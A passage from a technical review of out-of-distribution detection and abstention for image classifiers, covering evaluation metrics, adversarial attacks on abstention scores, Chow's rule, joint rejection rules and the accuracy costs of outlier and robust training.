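| Tiny ImageNet | 99.1 | 4.3 | 97.4 | 14.1 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 97.9 | 11.4 | 99.1 | 5.0 |
| House numbers | 89.9 | 50.9 | 99.1 | 5.0 |

ODIN accepted half of the house numbers despite an AUROC of 89.9%. When the team chose the threshold using CIFAR-100 photographs, ODIN accepted only 17.0% of house numbers but rejected 19.6% of valid images. Using some OOD images to set the threshold is fair as long as the test uses different ones.

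The paper proposes a new metric, AUTC, which averages both error rates over all thresholds between 0 and 1. Classifiers do better on it when their valid and OOD scores lie far apart, so that a slightly misplaced threshold does little harm. However, rescaling the scores changes AUTC. If all valid inputs score 0.6 and all OOD inputs 0.5, a simple formula can move them to 0.99 and 0.01 without changing any decision. The paper acknowledges this sensitivity and recommends also reporting error rates at a fixed threshold.

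Jung and Lau (2026), in *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners*, carried out a stricter test. Their classifier is a committee of 16 networks, and it abstains when the members disagree too much. The measure of disagreement is

J(x) = H(average output) − average of the members' H

where H is the entropy. If two members give two labels the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), J is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 in bits. If both say (0.5, 0.5), J is zero, because they agree that the input is ambiguous.

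The authors chose the threshold on a mixture of clean and adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs, so that the committee would be right on about 95% of the images it accepted. They then fixed the threshold and tested the committee on OOD images they had not used for training or tuning. Averaged over five trials, it accepted 13.72% of CIFAR-100 photographs and 9.75% of house numbers. AUROC was only slightly higher for CIFAR-100 (88.69%) than for house numbers (88.29%), even though the committee accepted more of the CIFAR-100 images.

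These acceptance rates are low partly because the threshold also rejects many valid inputs. It accepted only 64.89% of CIFAR-10 photographs with the mildest level of blur, noise and similar defects, although the committee classified 90.74% of them correctly. At the most severe level, it accepted 32.06%. A test should therefore report the shares of valid and OOD inputs accepted at the same threshold. The best combination depends on how common OOD inputs are and how harmful each type of mistake is.

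Jung and Lau also prove how far a measured accuracy can be trusted if the experimenter chose the threshold on the same images. Suppose a fixed committee sees N independent valid images, accepts a share c of them, and both accepts and misclassifies a share r. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true accuracy on accepted inputs is at least

1 − (r + e)/(c − e), where e = √( ln(4/δ) / 2N )

If a classifier accepts 7,600 of N = 10,000 images and gets 380 of those wrong, its measured accuracy on accepted images is 95%. For δ = 5%, e is 0.0148 and the guaranteed accuracy is 92.9%. The guarantee holds for every threshold at once, so choosing the threshold with the best results doesn't invalidate it. It covers only inputs from the same distribution as the N images, which excludes shoes.

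### What a sound attack test includes

An attack that fails may mean that the classifier is robust or that the attack was poor. Five steps help tell these apart:

1. Attack the abstention score itself, through everything that goes into it, including added noise, filters and extra networks.
2. Attack valid images alone, OOD images alone, and both together.
3. Increase the number of steps and random starting points until the result stops getting worse. For each image, keep the most harmful perturbation that any run finds.
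4. Add perturbations made on a different network, and searches that use no gradients.
5. Raise the pixel limit until the defence fails. With no limit, an attacker can turn a shoe into a 7, so a classifier that still seems to hold out shows that the attack is broken.

SaGD's experiments skipped the first step by attacking only the label and not the distance score. The third step matters because a single run can miss many errors. For CCAT, many runs together found far more errors than the best single run.

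The fourth step is to check for masked gradients, which give an attacker no useful direction even though harmful perturbations exist. For example, if a defender rounds the abstention score to one decimal place, its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD doesn't change the input. But most perturbations that fooled the unrounded score will still work, and an attacker can compute them on a copy of the network without the rounding. If a transferred or gradient-free attack does more damage than the gradient attack, masking is the likely cause.

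Jung and Lau illustrate how hard the first step can be. In the full version of their system, images that the committee rejects go to four specialist networks. Their attack checked at the start which route an image would take, then used that route's gradients throughout, even if the perturbed image switched to the other route. The system classified 63.0% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 13.2% for the original eight networks under a direct attack. Perturbations transferred from another network did less harm, leaving accuracy at 86.1%. This smaller effect doesn't rule out gradient masking, because the gradient attack ignored the switch between routes. Jung and Lau acknowledge this and leave an attack on the complete system to future work.

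### Why AUROC can fall to zero

An attack can push a classifier's AUROC well below the 50% that guessing gives. The attack moves the scores in a chosen direction rather than making them random, so the scores usually rank in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the wrong order.

Suppose the scores of valid inputs follow a bell curve centred on 2, those of OOD inputs follow one centred on 0, and both have a standard deviation of 1. AUROC is then Φ(gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the gap is the distance between the two centres. An attacker who can move any score by m reduces the gap to 2 − m by attacking one group, and to 2 − 2m by attacking both:

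| Size of the move, m | AUROC, one group attacked (%) | AUROC, both attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 24.0 | 0.2 |

Outlier exposure's 0.00% in the HALO comparison is an extreme case of the last column. The defender can't fix this by accepting low scores instead of high ones, because the classifier would then be wrong on every unperturbed input and the attacker could perturb inputs to shift their scores the other way.

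The table also shows why an AUROC of 50% under attack isn't a sign of partial robustness. A classifier that abstains at random has an AUROC of 50% under any attack, because its decisions to abstain don't depend on the input. Results under attack can therefore only be interpreted alongside the results without an attack.

### ROSS: averaging out the attack with noise

ROSS is a recent defence that needs no retraining, and its evaluation shows how these steps apply in practice. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, start from any existing abstention score and compute it on 25 noisy copies of the input. They take the median score M and the typical spread D, which is the median distance of the copies' scores from M. The final score is

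min(M, t) + max(0, M − t)·(1 + λ/D)

Here t is the value that 95% of held-out valid images exceed, and λ is 0.05. If an input's median is below t, the median is its score. If the median is above t, the excess is multiplied by a bonus that grows as the spread shrinks, because scores tend to vary less around valid inputs than around OOD ones.

With t = 0.6 and five copies instead of 25, a digit's copies might score 0.86, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91 and 0.93. The median M is then 0.90, D is 0.01 and the final score is 0.6 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.4. If a shoe's copies score 0.50, 0.70, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, M is still 0.90, but D is 0.08 and the final score is only 1.09. The threshold t prevents inputs with steady but low scores, such as some textures, from getting the bonus.

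The ROSS paper compares its method with two others that also perturb the input before scoring it, ODIN and PRO. ODIN perturbs the input to raise its score. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRO, which takes several gradient steps to lower the score and keeps the lowest value it finds, because the scores of OOD inputs tend to fall further than those of valid inputs. PRO works well when there is no attacker. On CIFAR-10, it raised the average AUROC of GEN, an entropy-based score, from 90.3% to 91.8% on an ordinary network and from 92.1% to 95.0% on one trained for robustness. ODIN reached 86.3% on the ordinary network, below the 89.8% of plain confidence.

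The attacks on ROSS took 40 PGD steps. One lowered the scores of valid images and the other raised the scores of OOD images. With CIFAR-100 as the valid set and a limit of 4/255, the average AUROC over six OOD sets was, in per cent:

| Score | Valid scores lowered | OOD scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| ODIN | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| ROSS with largest probability | 52.7 | 52.8 |
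| Distance to the decision boundary (fDBD) | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| PRO with fDBD | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| ROSS with fDBD | 57.1 | 58.5 |

ODIN helps when the attacker raises OOD scores and hurts when the attacker lowers valid ones. PRO does the opposite. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two figures, but its table fits its explanation.) This is probably because each method shifts the scores of valid and OOD images in the same direction. If an attacker has already lowered the valid scores, PRO lowers the OOD scores too and restores some of the original order. If the attacker has raised the OOD scores, PRO's small steps can't fully undo that, and they lower the valid scores as well.

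The pattern is less regular on CIFAR-10. At 4/255, ODIN differed from the largest probability by less than two points under either attack. PRO with fDBD gained 13.5 points against the score-lowering attack and 4.1 against the score-raising one.

ROSS improved on the base score against attacks in both directions, but its results at larger limits are modest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ROSS with fDBD had an AUROC of 59.1% when the attack lowered valid scores and 58.8% when it raised OOD scores. HALO reached 77.8% and 79.6% on the same six OOD sets at the same limit, but it requires adversarial training. With GEN as the base score, raising ROSS's noise level from 0.1 to 0.25 reduced AUROC from 84.7% to 58.8% without an attack, and from 54.3% to 50.5% under the score-raising attack at 8/255. The attack causes a smaller drop at the higher noise level only because the score is already almost uninformative.

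### Did the attacks on ROSS account for the noise and the median?

The main attacks on ROSS did not account for its noise, because they followed the gradient of the base score on the noiseless image. The noise has a standard deviation of about 25 brightness levels, three times the largest change an attacker could make at 8/255. A perturbation computed for the noiseless image may lose much of its effect once that noise is added. An adapted attack would average the gradient over many noisy copies of the image and look for a perturbation that works on most of them.

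Stoica and colleagues tried an attack of this kind against ROSS on CIFAR-10, with five copies and a limit of 4/255. It left AUROC about three points higher than the main attack did, so they conclude that the main attack is the stronger test. They cite earlier work in which averaging over noise helped attackers only when the noise was much greater. They also report that gradient-free attacks couldn't reliably harm ROSS at limits up to 8/255.

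The weak result could also mean that the search is failing, since an attack on the real target should do at least as well as one on a stand-in. The ROSS formula gives three reasons to expect this: the median of five scores passes on the gradient of only one copy, the bonus vanishes below t, and λ/D can change wildly when D is small. An attacker could avoid all three problems by optimizing the average base score over many noisy copies, which is smooth, and checking the result with the full formula. Trying this with 25 copies, more steps and all the pixel limits would settle the question much better than the single test at 4/255.

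The paper also tests attacks on valid images and on OOD images, but never on both at once. On CIFAR-10, ROSS with fDBD scores 86.6% without an attack and about 59% when either group is attacked at 8/255. Under the bell-curve model, these results imply a score of roughly 26% when both groups are attacked. Real scores don't follow the model exactly, but a joint attack would probably push ROSS well below 50%.

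### Rankings depend on how the network was trained

The reputations of most abstention scores rest on tests with one or two standard networks. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined how well rankings from such tests hold for other networks. They took 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes, such as adversarial training, blended images or longer schedules. They tested 21 abstention scores on each network, using eight OOD datasets in four groups that ranged from near-OOD photographs to MNIST digits and synthetic patterns.

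The kind of OOD image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between recipe and score came next at 21%, far more than either explained on its own. This interaction means that the best score depends on the recipe. If score A reaches 90% with the first recipe and 80% with the second, and score B does the reverse, both scores and both recipes average 85%, so comparing averages would miss the effect entirely. Without the near-OOD images, on which every score does poorly, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

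Several popular scores, including ReAct and SCALE, worked best or nearly best on the original 2015 recipe, which their inventors probably used to develop them. These scores clip or rescale a network's internal activations, and newer recipes change those activations. SCALE still had the best average rank over all 56 networks, but its results varied widely. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features at many layers, lost only 1.7 points on average when the recipe changed. OpenOOD v1.5 found similar reversals between datasets. The ASH score had the highest far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet, at 95.7%, but it reached 78.5% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.7% for plain confidence.

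More accurate networks weren't reliably better at abstaining either. Average AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76%, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further. The rise was mainly due to adversarially trained networks, which had both low accuracy and low AUROC. The proposed explanation for the decline is that recipes such as blending squeeze the features and logits into a narrower range, where valid and OOD inputs overlap more.

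Some scores also look good at detecting OOD inputs because they detect likely errors instead. Plain confidence separated correctly classified valid images from OOD ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but this fell to 67.7% for misclassified valid images. GRAM reached 89.7% for both, but it did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 50.0% compared with 84.8% for plain confidence. A system that should abstain on both its own likely errors and unfamiliar inputs needs a separate test for each.

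None of the 56 networks was trained to abstain, so the size of these effects may differ for networks trained with outlier exposure or its adversarial versions. The DOE and weight-averaging experiments suggest that such networks have the same problem, since the choice of score sometimes mattered as much as the training. Krumpl and colleagues recommend testing every score on networks trained with many recipes. Similarly, a new training method should be tested with several scores on each trained network, and the scores should be chosen before looking at the OOD test images.

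## How much accuracy on valid inputs does abstention cost?

A threshold that accepts 95% of valid inputs rejects the other 5%, many of which the classifier would have labelled correctly. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Training for abstention can also make the network less accurate on the inputs it accepts, and it can make the network fail on valid inputs that look slightly different from the training images.

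### Chow's rule

Suppose an error costs 1, an abstention costs c and a correct answer costs nothing. Let m(x) be the probability that the most likely label for x is correct. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − m(x), and abstaining costs c. The classifier should therefore abstain when

m(x) < 1 − c

This is Chow's rule. With c = 0.1, the classifier should answer only if m(x) is at least 0.9. With ten labels, m(x) is never below 0.1, so the classifier should always answer if c is 0.9 or more.

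Changing c moves the classifier along its risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate on accepted inputs against coverage. Take 1,000 valid inputs in five groups of 200, with m equal to 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.75 and 0.55:

| Lowest m accepted | Coverage | Expected errors | Error rate on accepted inputs | Best choice when c is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 20% | 2 | 1.0% | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 0.97 | 40% | 8 | 2.0% | 0.03 to 0.10 |
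| 0.90 | 60% | 28 | 4.7% | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 78 | 9.8% | 0.25 to 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 100% | 168 | 16.8% | above 0.45 |

Reducing coverage from 100% to 60% prevents 140 errors but loses 260 correct answers. At c = 0.2 the lower coverage is better, because the total penalty falls from 168 to 28 + 0.2 × 400 = 108. At c = 0.5 the total would rise to 228.

### Adding inputs that have no correct label

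Chow's rule covers only valid inputs. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule when some inputs are OOD. In its setup, any answer to an OOD input counts as a mistake, and abstaining on one carries no penalty.

Let π be the share of inputs that are OOD, and let d be the cost of accepting one. At a given x, answering has an expected cost proportional to

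(1 − π)·p_valid(x)·(1 − m(x)) + π·d·p_out(x)

and abstaining has a cost proportional to (1 − π)·p_valid(x)·c. Dividing both by (1 − π)·p_valid(x) shows that the classifier should abstain when

1 − m(x) + b·r(x) > c

Here r(x) = p_out(x)/p_valid(x) is the density ratio that an ideal abstention class learns, and b = dπ/(1 − π). Where p_valid(x) is zero, the classifier should always abstain. This is the paper's main theorem, with the costs rescaled so that a wrong label costs 1. (One formula in an appendix has the ratio upside down, which would favour accepting outliers. The theorem and its proof have it the right way up.)

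The rule is equivalent to m(x) < 1 − c + b·r(x), which is Chow's rule with a threshold that rises for inputs that look like outliers. If there are no OOD inputs, b is zero and the rule reduces to Chow's rule. If wrong labels on valid inputs carry no penalty, the term 1 − m(x) drops out and the rule depends only on the density ratio.

### Why one confidence threshold can't do both jobs

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD, accepting one costs as much as a wrong label, and c is 0.2. Then b is about 0.01. Here are four made-up inputs to a digit classifier:

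| Input | m | r | 1 − m + b·r | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 7 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Answer |
| Untidy 7 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Answer |
| Scrawl, 4 or 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.50 | Abstain |
| Shoe | 0.95 | 100 | 1.06 | Abstain |

A confidence threshold of 0.8 accepts the shoe. Raising it to 0.96 rejects the shoe but also the untidy 7. A threshold on r alone rejects the shoe, but one strict enough to reject the scrawl also rejects the clean 7.

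The problem remains even if the classifier's probabilities are perfect, because they cover only the known labels. Suppose a classifier was trained only on the digits 0 to 8. For one image, the true probabilities are 81% for a 4, 9% for a 7 and 10% for a 9. For another, they are 9%, 1% and 90%. The classifier leaves out the 9, so it gives both images 90% for a 4 and 10% for a 7, even though the first is probably a 4 and the second is probably a 9. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that for any confidence threshold, there is a case of this kind in which the threshold makes the wrong decision on every input.

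### Does the joint rule work in practice?

Nobody knows m and r exactly, so the method estimates them. It uses the classifier's confidence for m. For r, it uses either an existing OOD score, which needs no outliers, or a separate output trained to distinguish valid images from outliers.

The main experiments used CIFAR-100 as the valid set and a test set that was half OOD. The team counted an accepted OOD image three times as heavily as a mislabelled valid one and averaged the resulting risk over all abstention rates. Lower is better:

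| Method | House numbers | Textures | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.318 | 0.350 | 0.337 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.312 | 0.259 | 0.305 |
| Joint rule, r from the size of the features | 0.223 | 0.241 | 0.286 |
| Joint rule, r from a residual of the features | 0.204 | 0.461 | 0.308 |
| Joint rule, r learned from outliers | 0.289 | 0.249 | 0.305 |

The residual score measures how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of the training images' features. On its own, it had an AUROC of 96.3% on house numbers and 43.2% on textures, which is worse than guessing, so the joint rule built on it was the best method for house numbers and the worst for textures. The rule is sound, but a bad estimate of r can make it worse than plain confidence. This also happened on ImageNet, where the residual version gave the lowest risk on five of eight OOD sets but did worse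 than plain confidence on the other three.

### What a 5% refusal rate means in use

The consequences of a threshold depend on how common OOD inputs are, which does not affect AUROC or FPR95. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1% are invalid. Its threshold accepts 95% of valid inputs, and its FPR95 is 25.38%, the figure DOE reached on CIFAR-100. The system then refuses 49,500 of the 990,000 valid inputs. It refuses 7,462 of the 10,000 invalid inputs and accepts the other 2,538. Only about 13% of its abstentions are on invalid inputs.

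The picture changes completely with the base rate:

| Invalid share of inputs | Valid inputs refused | Invalid inputs accepted | Share of abstentions on invalid inputs | Valid inputs refused per invalid input caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49,950 | 254 | 1.5% | 67 |
| 1% | 49,500 | 2,538 | 13.1% | 6.6 |
| 10% | 45,000 | 25,380 | 62.4% | 0.6 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 126,900 | 93.7% | 0.07 |

The last column gives the break-even ratio of harms. At a base rate of 1%, the threshold is worth using only if accepting an invalid input is at least 6.6 times as harmful as refusing a valid one. That may well be true for a medical scanner, but it probably isn't for an app that identifies garden birds. The calculation slightly understates the threshold's benefit, because the classifier would have mislabelled some of the refused valid inputs.

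A better detector would hardly help at this threshold. Even if it caught all 10,000 invalid inputs, they would make up only 17% of the abstentions, because it would still refuse 49,500 valid inputs. A classifier that catches 75% of invalid inputs would have to refuse only 0.75% of valid inputs for half of its abstentions to be on invalid ones. Few operators would therefore want the threshold used by FPR95 when invalid inputs are rare, and the share of OOD inputs accepted at 99% or 99.5% coverage would be a more useful measure.

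The combined risk can depend on the share of OOD images, which benchmarks with equal numbers of valid and OOD images don't show. Narasimhan and colleagues repeated their test with different mixtures. For plain confidence on house numbers, the combined risk for the same network was 0.171 when a quarter of the images were OOD and 0.501 when three quarters were.

### Does more abstention always cost coverage?

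Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that enlarging the region where a classifier abstains always trades one kind of error for another. They consider a two-class classifier with a fixed decision boundary and an abstention region of any shape. They describe an attack only by how it changes the distribution of each class's inputs.

As in the CARL experiments, abstaining counts as an error on clean inputs but not on attacked ones. If the abstention region grows on both sides of the boundary, the error on clean inputs (nominal error) rises and the error on attacked inputs (adversarial error) falls.

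The proof only has to look at the added part of the region. Clean inputs there that used to get the right label now get none, which raises the nominal error. Attacked inputs there that used to get the wrong label now get none, which lowers the adversarial error. Nothing else changes. Both changes are strict as long as some inputs of each kind fall in the added part. (The printed proof assigns the attacked inputs to the wrong sides of the boundary, but the conclusion still follows.)

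One of their examples shows how much the theorem leaves open. Each input is a single positive number. Both classes follow exponential distributions, with rates 1.5 and 0.5, and the attack changes the rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at 1.1, the errors work out as follows:

| Abstains on | Nominal error (%) | Adversarial error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.8 | 40.2 |
| 0.6 to 1.7 | 49.0 | 23.6 |
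| 0.4 to 2.0 | 59.0 | 16.7 |
| 1.1 to 4.0 | 52.8 | 27.3 |

The abstention region grows from the first row to the second and again to the third, and each time one error falls while the other rises, as the theorem requires. But both errors are lower for the region from 0.6 to 1.7 than for the region from 1.1 to 4.0. The theorem doesn't compare these two because neither contains the other. Moving a badly placed abstention region can therefore make a classifier more robust and let it answer more clean inputs. Once the region is well placed, making the classifier more robust means answering fewer clean inputs, unless the decision boundary moves too.

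Al Makdah and colleagues found the same pattern with ten classes. They trained four MNIST classifiers, perturbed pixels by up to 0.3 and gradually raised the confidence threshold. Nominal error rose and adversarial error fell for all four. In this theorem, the only loss on clean inputs is coverage, because the boundary is fixed and no clean input gets a new wrong label. This loss is separate from the lower bounds on Rejectron's errors and abstentions, which arise because training data are limited.

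### Accuracy after adversarial training

Adversarial training does move the boundary, so it can add wrong labels on clean inputs. HALO's experiments help to separate the cost of robustness from the cost of training on outliers. In the CIFAR-10 comparison below, Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose settings that gave most of the networks about the same accuracy under attack. AUROC is for unperturbed images, and all figures are in per cent:

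| Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.6 | 48.0 | 71.9 |
| TRADES with helper term | 83.6 | 47.6 | 76.3 |
| HALO without helper term | 83.4 | 47.1 | 90.2 |
| HALO | 84.2 | 47.6 | 92.0 |
| HALO with a second helper term, for outliers | 83.9 | 42.8 | 90.9 |

An ordinary network of this design typically labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so robust training lowers accuracy by more than ten points. Training on outliers doesn't seem to lower it further. TRADES with the helper term is the same as HALO with the outlier weight η set to zero, and raising η to 2 changed clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by no more than the variation between runs, while AUROC rose by almost 16 points. On CIFAR-100, where the two networks again differed only in η, clean accuracy rose from 58.3% to 60.5%, and accuracy under attack was 23% for both.

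Raising the outlier weight η while keeping everything else fixed improved AUROC with and without attacks, but slightly lowered both clean and attacked accuracy. This makes sense, because a larger η puts more of the training effort into flat outputs.

The robustness weight β mattered much more. A low β gave high clean accuracy and a high AUROC on unperturbed images, but a lower AUROC when the attacker perturbed both valid and OOD images. Raising β from 3 to 6 helped against this combined attack but hurt against attacks on either set alone. The authors attribute the harm to the network's lower AUROC before the attack. Raising β this far is therefore a poor choice for anyone who expects attacks on only one of the two sets.

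HALO can also use different weights for valid images and outliers, but tuning them helped only slightly. The best setting against attacks on valid images raised AUROC from 77.6% to 78.0%, and the best one against attacks on OOD images raised it from 80.1% to 80.7%. Very unequal weights made both results worse.

Robust training also weakens abstention on unperturbed images. HALO's FPR95 on these images, averaged over the six OOD sets, was 35.8%, compared with 14.4% for plain outlier exposure. If 1% of inputs are invalid, HALO would accept about 3,580 invalid inputs per million inputs, compared with 1,440 for outlier exposure at the same coverage.

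### Do these methods measure the wrong thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most abstention scores are misconceived. Confidence measures how sure the network is about which known label applies, not whether the input comes from the training distribution. In terms of the joint rule, these methods substitute 1 − m(x) for r(x).

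The paper gives examples of high confidence on OOD inputs and low confidence on valid ones. A small network trained to distinguish cars from trucks classified dogs as trucks with as much confidence as it did real trucks. ImageNet photographs that show several objects are valid inputs but get uncertain labels, and confidence-based scores separated them from OOD photographs with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 large networks and three OOD sets, plain confidence had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

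Scores based on distances between features can fail too, because a classifier learns only the features that separate its training classes. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate, but it gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A distance score separated dogs from the valid images with an AUROC of 53.7%. No score computed from those features could do much better, because they contained little of the information that distinguishes dogs from cats.

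More training data doesn't solve this. Methods that measure disagreement between plausible networks become less sensitive as data accumulate, because fewer networks remain plausible. With unlimited valid data, no disagreement would remain, even though OOD inputs would still exist.

The argument is convincing for classifiers that have seen only valid inputs. It is weaker against training with outliers, because an abstention class or a separate "valid or outlier" output does estimate r(x). Narasimhan and colleagues show that if the separate output's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by e, its estimate of the probability that an input is valid is off by at most √(e/2) on average, or 0.1 when e = 0.02. Li and colleagues end by calling for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and training with outliers does this for the outliers it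 uses.

They accept that an extra class is the most natural remedy, but doubt that anyone can collect representative outliers. They trained a network with keyboards and porcupines as valid classes, and cups and skyscrapers as outliers. It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The bound above doesn't help with hamsters, because it averages only over valid inputs and training outliers.

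One way to get representative outliers is to collect unlabelled inputs from the system while it is in use. Most of them will be valid, but the density ratio can be corrected for that. If a share w of the collected inputs is valid, then

p_collected(x)/p_valid(x) = w + (1 − w)·r(x)

On inputs that are certainly valid, r is zero and the left side equals w, which gives an estimate of w. If w is 0.9 and the ratio at some x is 10, then r(x) = (10 − 0.9)/0.1 = 91.

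Narasimhan and colleagues tested this with a collection of 90% valid and 10% OOD images, where the OOD images came from the same source as those in the test. On textures, the joint rule with the learned ratio had a risk of 0.218, compared with 0.264 for outlier exposure and 0.402 for plain confidence. When the outliers were random web images instead, the learned ratio did worse on house numbers than scores that used no outliers. Training on outliers therefore estimates the right quantity, but it does so reliably only for the kinds of outlier included in training.

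### Valid inputs that look different

Li and colleagues also report a direct loss of accuracy. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure, using TIN597 as the outliers, and repeated each run three times. They tested the networks on shifted images of the CIFAR-10 classes. These were photographs from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy on the shifted images by over 10%, and also lowered it on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

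This loss comes on top of any lost coverage, because the test counted the most probable label even when the network was unsure. The training target itself doesn't require the loss, since the ideal output under outlier exposure mixes the true label probabilities with equal ones, which leaves their order unchanged. But the mixing can make the gap between labels tiny. If a shifted image looks 95% likely to be an outlier, and its two possible labels have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ideal outputs for those labels are 0.14 and 0.10. The gap is 0.04, compared with 0.8 without outlier exposure, so a small error in the network's output is enough to reverse their order.

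The choice of outliers probably made the result worse. TIN597, the STL-10 photographs and most of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, so the network may have learned to give flat outputs on STL-10 and CINIC-10 images because of their source. But this can't explain a loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

The training recipe may matter too. Li and colleagues trained from scratch for 100 epochs, with two outliers for every valid image. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly added outliers only for the last ten epochs, and accuracy on valid images hardly changed. HALO used the same TIN597 outliers, with one for every valid image, and lost no accuracy on ordinary test images. Neither comparison covered accuracy on shifted images, though. The loss of over 10% comes from one network design, one valid set and one set of outliers, so it may not apply to outlier exposure in general. It is still a good reason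 to include shifted images in every test of abstention training.

Abstention can also reduce coverage on shifted images even when accuracy doesn't fall. The committee of networks that Jung and Lau tested abstained on about a third of mildly corrupted photographs, although it could label nine tenths of them correctly. Under the joint rule, this happens when r(x) is high for blurred valid images, because clean training images are rarely blurred. One remedy is to add blurred images with their correct labels to the valid training set, which raises p_valid(x) for such images and lowers the ratio. Developers must first decide which kinds of changed images the classifier should still label. A hospital may want its classifier to label scans from a new machine as usual, or to pass them to a doctor until someone has checked the results, and the training data have to reflect that choice.
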